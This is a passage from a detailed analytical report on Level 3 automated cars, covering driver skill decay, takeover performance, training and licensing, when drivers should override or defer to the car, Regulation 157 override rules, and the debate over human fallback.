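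The analogy between pilots and drivers is weakest on practice, and the difference favours the driver. The pilots did worst at tasks that automation had taken over completely, whereas the owner of a Level 3 car still watches for hazards and makes decisions every time she drives herself to the shops. The pilot results are therefore good evidence that thinking skills can fade while manual skills hold up, but not of how much either would fade in a driver.

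### People who stopped driving

People who have gone without driving provide more direct evidence. Trösterer, Gärtner and colleagues (2016), in *You never forget how to drive*, examined skilling and deskilling with automated cars in mind. SECAN-Lab's *Driver Questionniares* describes the plan for a related survey at the University of Luxembourg, which compares frequent drivers with people who had returned to driving after a long break to find out which skills disappear and how soon. *Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018), by an overlapping team, reports that initial skilling had a larger effect than deskilling in an online study, so how well people had learned to drive apparently mattered more than how long they had gone without driving.

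This is reassuring for experienced drivers, but it relies on self-reports. Someone who felt at ease after an hour back at the wheel may not have noticed that she was braking later than she used to. A survey of people who returned to driving may also miss those who found it frightening and gave it up again.

*Effect of driving inactivity on driver's lateral positioning control* (Upahita, Wong and Lum, 2018) examined what happens to driving skill when people don't drive after passing their test, as is fairly common in Singapore. The study compared active drivers, newly licensed drivers, people who had never driven since getting their licence, and people without one. On a simulated expressway with free-flowing traffic, lane-keeping appeared to deteriorate after about three months without driving. It worsened faster on more complex tasks, where it could fall almost to the level of people who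 had never had lessons.

Lane-keeping is part of vehicle control, which should last, so this result differs from the pilots', probably because the new drivers had learned the skill less well. A pilot with 18,000 hours has practised far beyond the point of competence, which psychologists call overlearning, while a new driver has barely reached that point. Arthur and colleagues could not determine how much overlearning helps, because only 30 of their results included information about it, but other reviews they cite rate it among the strongest protections against decay.

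Upahita and colleagues compared separate groups, so the inactive drivers may have been less able or less interested from the start. Even so, the two findings together suggest that an experienced driver who stops for a year will probably still stay in her lane, while a driver who stops three months after her test may not.

### How much practice is left

Few owners of Level 3 cars will stop driving by hand. Suppose a driver covers 12,000 km a year, half of it on motorways, and the system does 90 per cent of the motorway driving. Her manual motorway driving falls from 6,000 km to 600 km a year, or about 12 km a week. Her total manual driving falls by less than half, from 12,000 km to 6,600 km.

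| Share of motorway driving automated | Manual motorway driving per year | All manual driving per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 km | 12,000 km |
| 10% | 5,400 km | 11,400 km |
| 50% | 3,000 km | 9,000 km |
| 90% | 600 km | 6,600 km |

A system that works only in traffic jams would belong near the second row and seems unlikely to affect anyone's driving skill much. The last row requires a system that works at full motorway speed in most conditions.

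The remaining 6,600 km should give the driver plenty of practice in basic steering and braking. They give her less practice in skills particular to motorways, such as judging how fast a car is approaching from behind at 130 km/h. Her skill in handling rare events suffers most. If a motorway event demands a quick decision once every 1,000 km, a driver who used to meet six a year would now meet one while driving manually about every 20 months. A takeover request may present her with such an event.

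The 600 km include more slip roads, roadworks and heavy rain than average motorway driving, because the system hands back control or does not start in those conditions. Each of these kilometres is probably better practice than one spent cruising in an empty lane. But this is also the hardest driving, and she would come to it with less recent experience than before.

Percentages can exaggerate the loss too. A sales representative who drives 36,000 km a year on motorways and automates 90 per cent of it still drives 3,600 km by hand, six times as much as the first driver. It is not known how much manual driving is enough to keep the skill, so the example shows where to look for decay but does not predict that any will occur.

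### Lasting decay and short carry-over

A driver may drive badly just after a takeover without having lost any skill. Carry-over effects are the temporary after-effects of a spell of automation. The drivers in the simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues, for instance, needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car, although they had been out of control of it for only a few minutes. On public roads, a driver's gaze takes at least 15 seconds to return to its normal pattern after a takeover request, according to research cited by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*

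Carry-over fades by itself as the driver resumes driving, and it can affect someone who drives by hand every day. Skill decay builds up over months, and only practice reverses it. The two may combine in a takeover, because the driver has no time to warm up before she needs whatever skill she has left.

Carry-over and skill decay are hard to separate in an experiment. Letting people drive manually for ten minutes before the test would remove carry-over, but the practice might also restore some of the lost skill before anyone measured it. *Procedural skill retention and decay* identifies confusing retention with relearning as a problem across the field. A better design would give long-term users of automation and similar drivers without it the same half-hour of automated driving, then compare how the two groups handle the first hazard afterwards. Carry-over would then affect both groups alike,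 so any remaining difference would be more likely to reflect decay. Also testing the users before they bought the car would improve the design further.

None of the driving studies described above follows the same people through a year or more of Level 3 use. Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2026) leave the possible loss of skill under prolonged use to future research. They also report that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems because of low demand, high hardware costs and the narrow conditions in which the systems work, so this research may have to wait until more people own such cars.

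There is some evidence from repeated use, but it concerns behaviour rather than skill. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which people new to Level 2 reported that, over a long period of use, they did more things other than driving and felt less uncomfortable about not watching the system. They also cite two road studies in which drivers responded to takeover requests faster over successive rides. People can evidently get better at responding to requests while paying less attention to the road, but we can't tell from either result whether they could still judge a gap in fast traffic.

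### Drivers who never acquire the skill

Someone who buys a Level 3 car soon after passing her test may never build up much motorway skill to lose. If she drives 600 km a year manually on motorways, she would need ten years to gain the experience that a new driver without automation gets in one.

In *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover*, Dai, Han and colleagues (2026) compared Level 3 takeovers by 26 novices and 25 experienced drivers in a moving-base simulator. The drivers faced two conflict scenarios, with either 10 or 30 vehicles per kilometre. The experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and swerved less sharply. Experience thus improved the quality of the takeover, specifically vehicle control, which experienced people seem to retain best.

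Drivers also took over faster in the denser traffic, which adds to the conflicting results on how traffic density affects takeover speed. Dai and colleagues suggest that differences in driving culture may be part of the reason. They identified turning the wheel sharply and taking over with one hand as risky, because either can leave the driver badly positioned if the airbag goes off. Drivers could learn to avoid both in a single lesson.

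The comparison probably understates the problem, because the novices had learned on cars without automation and were starting to build skill in the usual way. The experiment cannot show how someone would drive after five years in which the car did most of the motorway driving. Such a driver would count as experienced by the date on her licence, and might consider herself experienced too. The results also don't prove that experience made the difference, since experienced drivers may differ from novices in age and caution.

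### Managing the system

Drivers of Level 3 cars also need to manage the system itself, a skill that older drivers never learned. They have to know which mode the car is in, what it can handle, and how to take back control cleanly. Bazilinskyy and colleagues tried to find out what good performance looks like by studying eight assessors at the Dutch licensing authority, CBR, who train new driving examiners.

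Each assessor sat behind a partition in the back of a Renault Espace, with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a television screen. A professional driver at the front acted as an automated lane keeping system in real traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. The assessors took over by pressing two buttons on the wheel, and said aloud what they were thinking. Over sessions averaging 73 minutes, they received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, and they took control another 43 times without a request.

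A language model sorted the transcripts into five themes, and a researcher checked the quotations against the recordings. When they received a takeover request, the assessors immediately looked all round the car and wanted to know why the system had issued it. They also took over without a request when the system's driving held up other traffic. They watched the road throughout and checked that the mode had changed. One found that pressing the buttons too early, while the screen was still changing, seemed to have no effect.

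Bazilinskyy and colleagues turn this into four things a driving test could assess, all of which depend on continuous supervision: checking all round before acting, looking for the reason for a takeover request, stepping in when the system is obstructing traffic, and confirming the driving mode after each change.

The first and last of these are sensible for anyone. But a car at 130 km/h travels 108 m during a three-second check all round, so a candidate would have to learn when there is time only for a glance. The search for a cause is less well founded. The experimenters issued some requests at random, so some of the assessors' puzzlement came from requests that had no cause. Requests were also frequent, which gave the assessors good reason to stay alert. They received about one every seven minutes, not counting the four that were escalations of earlier ones.

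The requirement to keep watching is the most doubtful as a standard for Level 3. The assessors behaved like good supervisors of a Level 2 car, which some of them attributed to their profession. One acknowledged that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less often, and thinking aloud must have kept all the assessors attentive. Bazilinskyy and colleagues reply that an examiner should look for the expert ideal, whatever people do later. But a test that fails candidates for looking away would penalise them for something Level 3 permits. Testing how well candidates recover after looking away would be more useful, but these assessors hardly ever looked away.

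Managing the system is also no substitute for driving. The dummy wheel did not control the car, so the study could not measure how the assessors would have driven after pressing the buttons.

### Training, manual driving and licences

Takeover training is the most obvious remedy, and drivers respond faster after one or two requests. To be useful on the road, though, training must still improve their driving months later and in situations they did not rehearse. Arthur and colleagues found that people keep a skill better when the test resembles the training, which favours practice in the driver's own car with its own alarm. But practising failures did not help the pilots, which suggests that drivers should not rehearse the same event each time. A course should therefore keep the car and its signals the same but vary the reason for the request.

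Drawing on interviews with pilots, *Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* recommends repeated transition training, good initial education, constant awareness of the automation mode and a realistic level of trust. Drivers most often lack the repetition, as they may get only one demonstration at the dealer's. People lose half the gain in accuracy after six or seven months without use, so the benefit of a single session would not last when the event it covers occurs once a year. Casner and colleagues note that computer-based simulators may be good enough to maintain thinking skills, and a short exercise on a screen at home would cost far less than a day on a test track.

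Requiring some manual driving addresses the loss of skill directly. To raise the manual share of the example driver's motorway travel from 10 to 25 per cent, she would have to drive another 900 km a year manually, or about 17 km a week. The kind of driving matters at least as much as the amount. If the car hands over on a clear, straight road, she practises holding a lane, which she was unlikely to forget. Joining the motorway, overtaking and leaving would also exercise her judgement. However, the extra driving carries the ordinary risk of manual driving, and if the system drives more safely than she does, that added risk would have to be weighed against better takeovers. Without evidence on how quickly drivers' skills fade, a regulator has no good basis for deciding how much manual driving to require.

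*Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (Wada, 2019) explores shared control as a way around the trade-off between assisting drivers and maintaining their skill. The car and the driver steer or brake together, so the system can reduce her workload while she continues to learn. Wada concedes that little is known about how to achieve both at once. Shared control suits the parts of a journey that a Level 3 system does not cover, because it requires the driver to keep her hands on the wheel and so prevents her from doing other tasks, such as reading, that Level 3 allows.

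Casner and colleagues' other remedy is to follow the automation's actions more actively. This has the same drawback for Level 3, and they doubt that people can keep it up with a system that seldom fails.

Licensing could at least ensure that drivers have the skill to begin with. Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that candidates show they can drive and supervise automation before they are allowed to use a system that lets them disengage, much as pilots master manual flight before advanced autopilots. SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, considers targeted training during driving lessons very helpful but reports that opinion is divided on changing the formal requirements. A Dutch driving test lasts about 30 minutes, which is enough time for a takeover or two but too short to show how someone behaves after an hour of automation.

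A driving test taken at 18 also cannot detect whether skill has declined by 40. Aviation addresses this problem by limiting how long pilots can go without flying. A car could in principle apply a similar rule by counting the kilometres driven manually and offering a refresher when they fall too low. For experienced drivers, the evidence of decline is too limited to justify making this compulsory. The case for a compulsory rule is stronger for new drivers, whose lane-keeping appeared to deteriorate within months in Singapore and whose takeovers were less steady in the comparison by Dai and colleagues. If new drivers had to drive, say, 3,000 km manually on motorways before using Level 3, the driver in the example would need six months to qualify.

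## When to leave the response to the car

A driver who has kept all her skill can still use it at the wrong moment. If the car brakes hard while she is reading and no takeover request has sounded, she has a second or two to decide whether to intervene. Level 3 systems are usually designed for the driver to defer, which means leaving the response to the system when she could intervene, but the system may also be wrong.

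### Needless override and misplaced deference

A driver makes a needless override when she interrupts a correct response, for example by pressing the accelerator because she has not seen the debris the car is braking for. Leaving a wrong response alone is misplaced deference. The wrong response may be a failure to act, such as not braking for a stationary lorry, or an unnecessary action. TU Dresden (2022) staged an unnecessary action on a test track, where the car suddenly swerved to avoid an obstacle it had detected by mistake.

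Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley drew a similar distinction in *Humans and Automation* (1997) between "misuse", which is over-relying on automation, and "disuse", which is neglecting automation that would help. Misplaced deference is a momentary case of misuse, and needless override is a momentary case of disuse. The match is loose because their terms mostly describe how people use a system over time, and a driver who uses hers every day may still override it needlessly once. Also, a driver who is reading while the car drifts out of its lane hasn't noticed the drift, so she hasn't decided to rely on anything.

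Trust is an attitude that influences reliance, which is a behaviour. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do, and its *resolution* is how closely it follows differences in capability. Suppose a system is excellent in dry weather and poor in heavy spray. A driver who trusts it equally in both may be about right on average, but her trust has poor resolution. This matters because drivers tend to face the decision of whether to defer to the car in unusual conditions, where being right on average is least useful.

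### When the car brakes or swerves

*Do you trust me?* (2023), an experiment by Virginia Tech and Ford, tested whether drivers would choose to override a correct manoeuvre. It used a Wizard-of-Oz car, which an experimenter drove from the back seat. The 36 participants, aged 30 to 75, first spent about two hours on public roads, switching 20 times between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. Then, on a test track, the car followed another car at 45 mph (20 m/s) in Level 3 mode.

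About 78 m before a cardboard box in the lane, one of the two cars braked and the other swerved. For some participants, their own car braked and stopped about 9 m short of the box, and for the others it steered around the box. The researchers planned both manoeuvres at about 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²), which is firm but well below the tyres' limits.

Only two of the 34 drivers with usable video overrode the system, one during each manoeuvre. Just before the manoeuvre, 22 drivers were looking at the road, although Level 3 allowed them to look away. Eight of these 22 reached for the steering wheel, including the two who overrode the system. Of the 12 who were looking elsewhere, three reached for the wheel and none overrode the system. Most drivers then looked towards the danger. The share of time they spent looking straight ahead rose from 54 to 83 per cent when the car braked, and the share spent looking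 through the right of the windscreen, towards the box, rose from 6 to 51 per cent when it swerved.

More drivers reached for the wheel than for the brake. They may have trusted the car's braking more than its steering, but the training had also stressed that pressing the brake would switch the system off, so taking hold of the wheel let them prepare without interfering.

Both drivers who overrode the system pressed the brake, 2.3 and 3.0 seconds after the manoeuvre began. One then steered around the box instead of letting the car stop in front of it, and the other braked to a halt after the car had started to change lanes. Neither hit anything, and *Do you trust me?* concludes that drivers who intervene do so safely, but two cases are too few to support that. If *p* is the share of such overrides that are unsafe, two safe ones out of two give an upper limit for *p* of 78 per cent at 95 per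 cent confidence, from (1 − *p*)² = 0.05.

The low override rate is also uncertain. Two out of 34 is 6 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 20 per cent. Simulator studies summarised in the paper found higher rates. Becker and colleagues recorded overrides in 15.7 to 25.5 per cent of cases when the car braked for a vehicle cutting in, and some of these overrides led to collisions. Drivers with less trust in the system were more likely to intervene. In an experiment by Karakaya and Bengler, more than half the drivers intervened during minimum risk manoeuvres, but drivers are free to end those stops by taking over.

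Drivers in Becker and colleagues' study had far less room than those in the Virginia Tech study. The gap to the other vehicle was between 0.05 and 0.31 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds in the Virginia Tech study, calculated from 78 m at 20 m/s (the paper's discussion gives 1.5 seconds). People may readily let the car carry out a gentle manoeuvre with space to spare but still grab the controls when a crash seems imminent.

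Several features of the test-track event made it easy to defer to the car. There was no traffic apart from the car in front, and the researchers had told participants that the laps would show them every manoeuvre the system could perform. Participants also knew that the person in the back could take control if necessary, so some may have been deferring to him. The researchers attribute the lack of overrides to trust, but they did not measure it, and a driver who froze in surprise would look much the same on video as one who trusted the car. Because the car was always right, the experiment tested only whether participants would override it needlessly.

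*What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control* (Roche, Becker and Thüring, 2022) provides the better evidence on what happens once a driver overrides the car. Its 60 participants each sat in a simulated car as it steered around an obstacle and back into its lane eight times. During each manoeuvre, a sound signalled them to take over. The researchers varied how close the obstacle was and how much of the tyres' grip the manoeuvre used. Drivers responded very quickly and recognised which situations were more dangerous, but they braked and steered more than they needed to, which made them more likely to leave the lane or collide. *Do you trust me?* reports a similar result from a 2020 experiment by Roche and colleagues on automatic braking, in which drivers slowed too sharply or changed lanes unnecessarily.

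The sound prompted drivers to intervene, so they did not decide for themselves whether an override was justified. Drivers who intervene unprompted may do better because they have seen a real problem, or worse because they are frightened. Roche and colleagues therefore show how badly an override can go, while the Virginia Tech experiment gives a rough idea of how rarely drivers attempt one when the manoeuvre is mild.

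### Watching the road and still hitting the object

The evidence for misplaced deference is better, though most of it comes from Level 2. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, the car did not respond to an object in its lane, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed these 76 drives moment by moment. The researchers had told drivers to supervise throughout and that the system could not handle some things, such as objects in the lane. For 30 minutes, a Wizard-of-Oz Volvo followed another car at up to 70 km/h without trouble. The drivers then came upon an inflatable car or a rubbish bag in their lane. They could first see it from 206 m away, about 11 seconds ahead,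 before the car in front hid it again. That car swerved aside when the object was about 60 m, or three seconds, away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

In the last two seconds, all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and about half never steered. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference. Of the 30 drivers who were required to hold it, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were not. Afterwards, drivers rated how much they had trusted the system to handle the object.

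| Trust in the system to handle the object | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 |
| Middle | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 26 | 0 |

High-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object and low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds before, a difference of about 16 m at 70 km/h. Almost all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite the instructions. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who expects the car to brake sees the danger but waits for the system to respond, letting the obstacle loom larger before acting.

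Since drivers rated their trust after the event, its link with their response may be partly hindsight. A driver who hit the rubbish bag may explain it by saying that she trusted the car, and one who steered around it may conclude that she never did. But hindsight can't explain why people who were looking straight at the object failed to steer. Half an hour of faultless driving by the car could plausibly have led them to expect it to avoid the object.

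Expectations also depend on what people hear about a system. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, gave 96 people training that described their Level 2 car either accurately or inaccurately. On public roads, drivers who were led to expect a highly capable system took their hands off the wheel more, regardless of what the car could do. Training did not measurably change how fast drivers responded to a surprise on the test track. When a slow vehicle suddenly came into view, several drivers did not brake and relied on the adaptive cruise control. Afterwards, drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, but their stated trust did not fall significantly, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

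### What this implies for Level 3

The 28 per cent crash rate does not apply to Level 3. Those drivers were wrong to expect the car to act, since it was a Level 2 car. A Level 3 system has to stop for a stationary vehicle, so the same expectation would normally be correct and waiting harmless.

Neither open eyes nor a hand on the wheel ensures that a driver will step in when the system fails without a warning. That finding does carry over, and a Level 3 driver has even more reason to wait, because she has been told that the car handles such situations. Waiting also uses up nearly all the available time. At 130 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² has to start braking about 130 m before a stationary lorry. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s², close to what tyres allow, has to start about 82 m before it. If she waits until the car has clearly missed its braking point, she has at most 49 m, or 1.4 seconds,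 to recognise the failure and start braking. That is about half the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' pooled studies, though she might still be able to steer around the lorry.

Drivers who are not watching do worse still. In a test-track study described in DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024), 49 people read, answered emails or did something else of their choice in what they believed was a Level 3 car, while an experimenter secretly controlled it with a joystick. Each participant first received a takeover request that was either attributed to a sensor fault or had no apparent cause. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning. Nobody took over both safely and in time. Six recovered slightly late, with the car already partly across the line, and 40 took over too late or not at all.

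Most of these participants did not recognise the drift as dangerous, so they failed more from inattention than from trust. They had done much better with a clear request, putting their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average. The earlier request had also made them more watchful, raising the share of time they spent looking at the traffic and the controls from 35 to about 44 per cent, but it did not help them enough with the gradual drift.

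A takeover request removes the driver's doubt about who has to act. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) compares the supervised drives with an experiment in which the car needed no supervision for up to about 15 minutes and drivers received a takeover request shortly before the danger came into view. All the drivers in that experiment resumed control and none collided. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the request, but it does suggest that people are much better at responding to a request than at deciding for themselves that the car has failed.

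Drivers who correctly defer to the car at Level 3 could also learn a habit that is dangerous at Level 2. A driver who has twice watched her car stop for an obstacle may expect it to stop again on the next road, where it is only assisting her. *Do you trust me?* recommends studying this.

### What Regulation 157 lets the driver override

The introduction to Regulation 157 says that the driver can override the system at any time. The detailed rules qualify this, mainly to prevent accidental or harmful overrides.

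| Driver's input | Effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Overrides the car's steering | Exceeds a threshold of force and duration |
| Braking | Overrides the car's speed control | Is harder than the system's own braking |
| Accelerating | May override the car's speed control | Does not make the system breach the regulation |
| Off switch | Switches the system off | Needs a deliberate action, such as a double press, by a driver in control of the steering |

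Drivers can switch the system off without a takeover request by using the same steering or pedal inputs that end one. If a driver presses a pedal firmly without a hand on the wheel, this only starts a takeover request, and the car keeps steering. This protects a driver who stamps on the brake in fright while holding a tablet.

The steering threshold for taking over has to depend partly on whether the driver is attentive. The system counts her as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors, or if her head is turned mainly towards the driving task. A manufacturer can therefore make it easy for a driver who is watching the road to take over, and harder for one reaching for a bag to do so accidentally. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* includes accounts of unintended disengagement from drivers of Level 2 cars. One found it hard not to switch the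 system off when showing the car that his or her hands were on the wheel. Another said that the system disengages if it jerks the wheel while the driver is holding it. An emergency swerve could also disengage the system if the driver is resting a hand on the wheel, which is a good reason to require a minimum duration as well as a minimum force.

Stronger limits apply in an emergency manoeuvre, which the system must perform when braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision. The system may brake as hard as the car can, steer around the obstacle, or both. It may cross into another lane only if that is at least as safe as braking. During the manoeuvre, the United Nations text allows the system to delay switching off until the imminent risk of collision has passed. Separately, the system may weaken or ignore any driver input that it detects would cause an imminent collision, such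 as steering into a car alongside.

Both provisions guard against the overreactions that Roche and colleagues observed. They would have made little difference at Virginia Tech. A car travelling at 20 m/s can stop within 78 m by braking at 2.6 m/s², which would not count as an emergency under the regulation, so a driver holding the wheel could have switched the system off by braking.

The protection depends on the car's sensors. If the system swerves for an obstacle that does not exist, the rule on delayed deactivation also delays a driver who can see that the road is clear. The system also cannot stop a driver from steering into a motorcycle it has not detected. Both provisions are optional, so one manufacturer may let the driver interrupt an emergency stop while another does not. A driver who changes cars may learn the difference only in an emergency.

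After a successful emergency manoeuvre, the system carries on driving, so the driver does not need to do anything. If she wants to be prepared, she can hold the wheel without turning it, as several of the Virginia Tech drivers did. Holding the wheel does not switch the system off unless a takeover request or minimum risk manoeuvre is under way.

### Duties to act without a request

The system is usually designed for the driver to defer to it, but she may still have a duty to act when it has not issued a takeover request. Under J3016, she should respond to evident vehicle failures, although J3016 is an engineering standard and is not legally binding on her.

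Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the driver of a Level 3 car to resume control without delay when the system asks. She must also do so when she recognises, or obvious circumstances should make her recognise, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist. DEKRA summarises the duty as covering system faults and situations that endanger traffic.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places less responsibility on the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge. It treats a car as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The user-in-charge is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, but loses this protection if she fails to take over within the period set by a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request. The Act does not add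 a general duty to take over when the car has evidently failed but has not issued a transition demand.

If a tyre bursts, German law probably requires the driver to act, since the failure is obvious. The British scheme leaves the first response to the car, which suits a driver who has been told she need not watch. But it may also make a driver who notices that something is badly wrong less inclined to act.

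The German wording has the opposite weakness, because it depends on what counts as obvious. The drift in DEKRA's test was obvious to anyone looking through the windscreen, but the law allows a driver to look at something else. A driver will notice sudden hard braking, but it could mean either that the system has failed or that it is working correctly. A duty to act on obvious failures helps only when the driver can tell a failure from a correct response.

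### When deferring is the better choice

Suppose the car makes a sudden manoeuvre, and let *p* be the probability that its response is right. If the driver overrides, she rescues a fraction *r* of the wrong responses and spoils a fraction *s* of the right ones. Assume also that every bad outcome costs the same amount *L*. The expected losses are then

deferring: (1 − *p*)*L*

overriding: (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*L* + *spL*

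Deferring is better when *r*(1 − *p*) is less than *sp*, that is, when

*p* > *r* / (*r* + *s*)

If overriding the car corrects half of its wrong responses and makes a tenth of its right ones wrong, the threshold for leaving the response to the car is an accuracy of 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent.

| System is right | Bad outcomes per 1,000 if the driver always defers | If she always overrides |
|---|---|---|
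| 50% | 500 | 300 |
| 70% | 300 | 220 |
| 83.3% | 167 | 167 |
| 95% | 50 | 120 |
| 99% | 10 | 104 |

With a system that is right 99 per cent of the time, a driver who always overrides it would have ten times as many bad outcomes as one who always defers to it. In nearly all of those cases, the car would have responded correctly if the driver had not intervened.

No experiment has measured *r* and *s* for the same drivers in the same event, but the studies suggest how they might vary. In DEKRA's test, six of 49 distracted drivers (12 per cent) recovered the car. That figure is only a rough guide to *r* because it includes drivers who never tried. If *r* is 12 per cent and *s* is still 10 per cent, the threshold falls to about 55 per cent, so a driver who has been reading should defer even to a fairly poor system. If drivers overreact as they did in the simulator, *s* may be higher. If *s*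 is 30 per cent and *r* is 50 per cent, the threshold is about 63 per cent. A skilled driver who is watching the road, and who rescues nine in ten wrong responses but spoils one in ten right ones, should override unless the system is right more than 90 per cent of the time.

Treating the two losses as equal is also a simplification. Braking for a phantom obstacle on an empty road does little harm, while interrupting a correct emergency stop could cause a high-speed crash. If spoiling a right response is five times as harmful as leaving a wrong one alone, the threshold falls from 83 to 50 per cent. It rises again if the wrong response is a drift towards a barrier. The driver also has little to spoil in that case, because the car isn't carrying out any manoeuvre.

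### Why the driver cannot know the odds

The driver can learn little about *p* from her own experience. A thousand uneventful journeys show that the system copes with ordinary traffic, but the decision depends on how often the system is right when it does something surprising. By the usual formula, she would need to see 17 correct surprising responses in a row to be reasonably confident that such responses are right more than 83 per cent of the time. At one a year, that would take 17 years, and the manufacturer would probably have changed the software several times by then.

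She may not even learn from the events she does see. If the car brakes hard and no collision follows, she may not know whether the braking prevented one or there was nothing to hit. If she overrides the car, she never finds out what it would have done.

A published success rate would not settle the matter either, since *p* also depends on what she can see. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 sudden manoeuvres are responses to a real hazard and 50 are responses to nothing. The system is right 95 per cent of the time, which is well above the threshold. Now suppose that the driver looks up and sees no hazard. If a careful look misses a real hazard one time in five, she will see nothing in 190 of the 950 justified manoeuvres and in all 50 of the unjustified ones. The chance that the car is right is then

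190 / (190 + 50) ≈ 79%

which is just below the threshold, so overriding is slightly better. If she has had time only for a glance that misses half of all real hazards, the figure is 475/525, or about 90 per cent, and she should defer. The less she has been able to see, the less her failure to see a reason counts against the car. But a driver who has just looked up is in a poor position to judge how much she has missed.

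Unusual conditions make each of these quantities harder to judge. Heavy spray or low sun may cause the system to make more mistakes, but it also makes real hazards harder for the driver to see. Whether such conditions impair the car more than the driver depends on the car's sensors. Radar, for instance, works through spray that blocks the view of both a camera and a person.

The car could help by showing the driver what it is responding to. Regulation 157 requires only a visual signal that an emergency manoeuvre is under way. A display that marked the detected object's position would tell her where to look, so she would learn more from a check if she had time for one. The display would be less useful for a false detection, which would look the same as a real one.

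## Whether a human fallback can be relied on

Level 3 relies on a person who has stopped watching the road to resume driving within seconds. The case against it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People whom the car releases from monitoring disengage from the road.
2. Some of them will not be ready within the time the car allows.
3. An automatic stop is not safe everywhere.
4. The design therefore leaves a risk that better takeover requests cannot remove.

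Few critics state the whole argument. The first two premises go back to Bainbridge, who was writing about other industries. In early 2026, Reuters reported that some executives and experts thought passing control between car and driver was unworkable or unsafe. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, doubted the car as much as the driver. He told Reuters that the difficulty is building a car that can detect when it needs a person, warn her and keep driving until she takes over. He put the time she needs to take over at six seconds or more, and would prefer a Level 4 car that can drive itself in enough conditions to be useful.

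In remarks quoted by Reuters, other critics objected to Level 3 on commercial rather than safety grounds. John Krafcik, who used to run the robotaxi company Waymo, said that carmakers and customers were finding it not worth the trouble. Paul Thomas of the supplier Bosch questioned whether it would ever make financial sense.

### The systems that carmakers sold

The replies to the argument depend on what a Level 3 car is allowed to do, and the first such cars were allowed to do very little. Hua and colleagues compared the three systems on sale by 2025. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* adds the later German speed limit for the Mercedes-Benz system, and BMWBlog adds the weather limits for BMW's.

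| | Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2021, Japan | 2022, Germany; later California and Nevada | 2024, Germany |
| Top speed | About 50 km/h | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h in Germany; 40 mph in the US | 60 km/h |
| Conditions | Congestion on divided highways | Approved motorways; in the US, daylight and good weather only | Mapped divided highways; no roadworks, toll plazas, rain or wintry weather below 3 °C |
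| If the driver does not respond | Moves to the outermost lane, or the shoulder if there is one, and stops | Stops in its lane with hazard lights on and contacts emergency services | Stops in its lane with hazard lights on |

### Replies to the three premises

A defender of Level 3 can accept that drivers disengage, since they only have to remain receptive to a takeover request. Driver monitoring is meant to detect drivers who are no longer receptive. BMW, for example, combines a camera that tracks eye opening and head position with sensors in the steering wheel and pedals.

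This reply holds only if drivers stay receptive after months of uneventful journeys, and no study has followed owners for long enough to find out. The monitoring must also detect drivers who are unable or unfit to take over. Hua and colleagues list sleeping, leaving the seat and driving under the influence among the documented kinds of misuse. A seat sensor will detect an empty seat, but monitoring blinks and head movements may not reveal that a driver is drunk.

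Drivers who are not ready in time do less harm if the car never relies on them in an emergency. A system that brakes for a stationary lorry by itself can reserve takeover requests for events that unfold slowly, such as the end of a traffic jam. Low speed also helps. In Smith's six seconds, a car covers 100 m at 60 km/h but 217 m at 130 km/h.

This assumes that the car always recognises what it cannot handle, which has not been tested. If the car misses something, it neither asks the driver to take over nor stops automatically, and test-track studies show that even drivers who are watching may fail to step in. Narrow limits also mean that the car may have to hand back control more often. Honda's system, for example, may prompt the driver once traffic exceeds about 50 km/h. On a road where traffic jams keep clearing and forming again, a driver could get many requests in an hour. Each would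 be easy to answer, but the more there are, the more chances she has to miss one.

The automatic stop is least dangerous in a queue. A collision there is also less severe, since a car at 130 km/h has nearly five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 60 km/h. Besides stopping, Honda's system can leave the lane, and Mercedes-Benz's calls the emergency services. That call matters most when the driver has fallen ill.

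However, if the system issues a takeover request because traffic is speeding up and the driver doesn't respond, her car stops just as the traffic around it accelerates. The low-speed defence holds only if traffic stays slow until she responds or somebody moves the car. None of the three manufacturers appears to have published how often its cars have stopped in a live lane, or what happened next.

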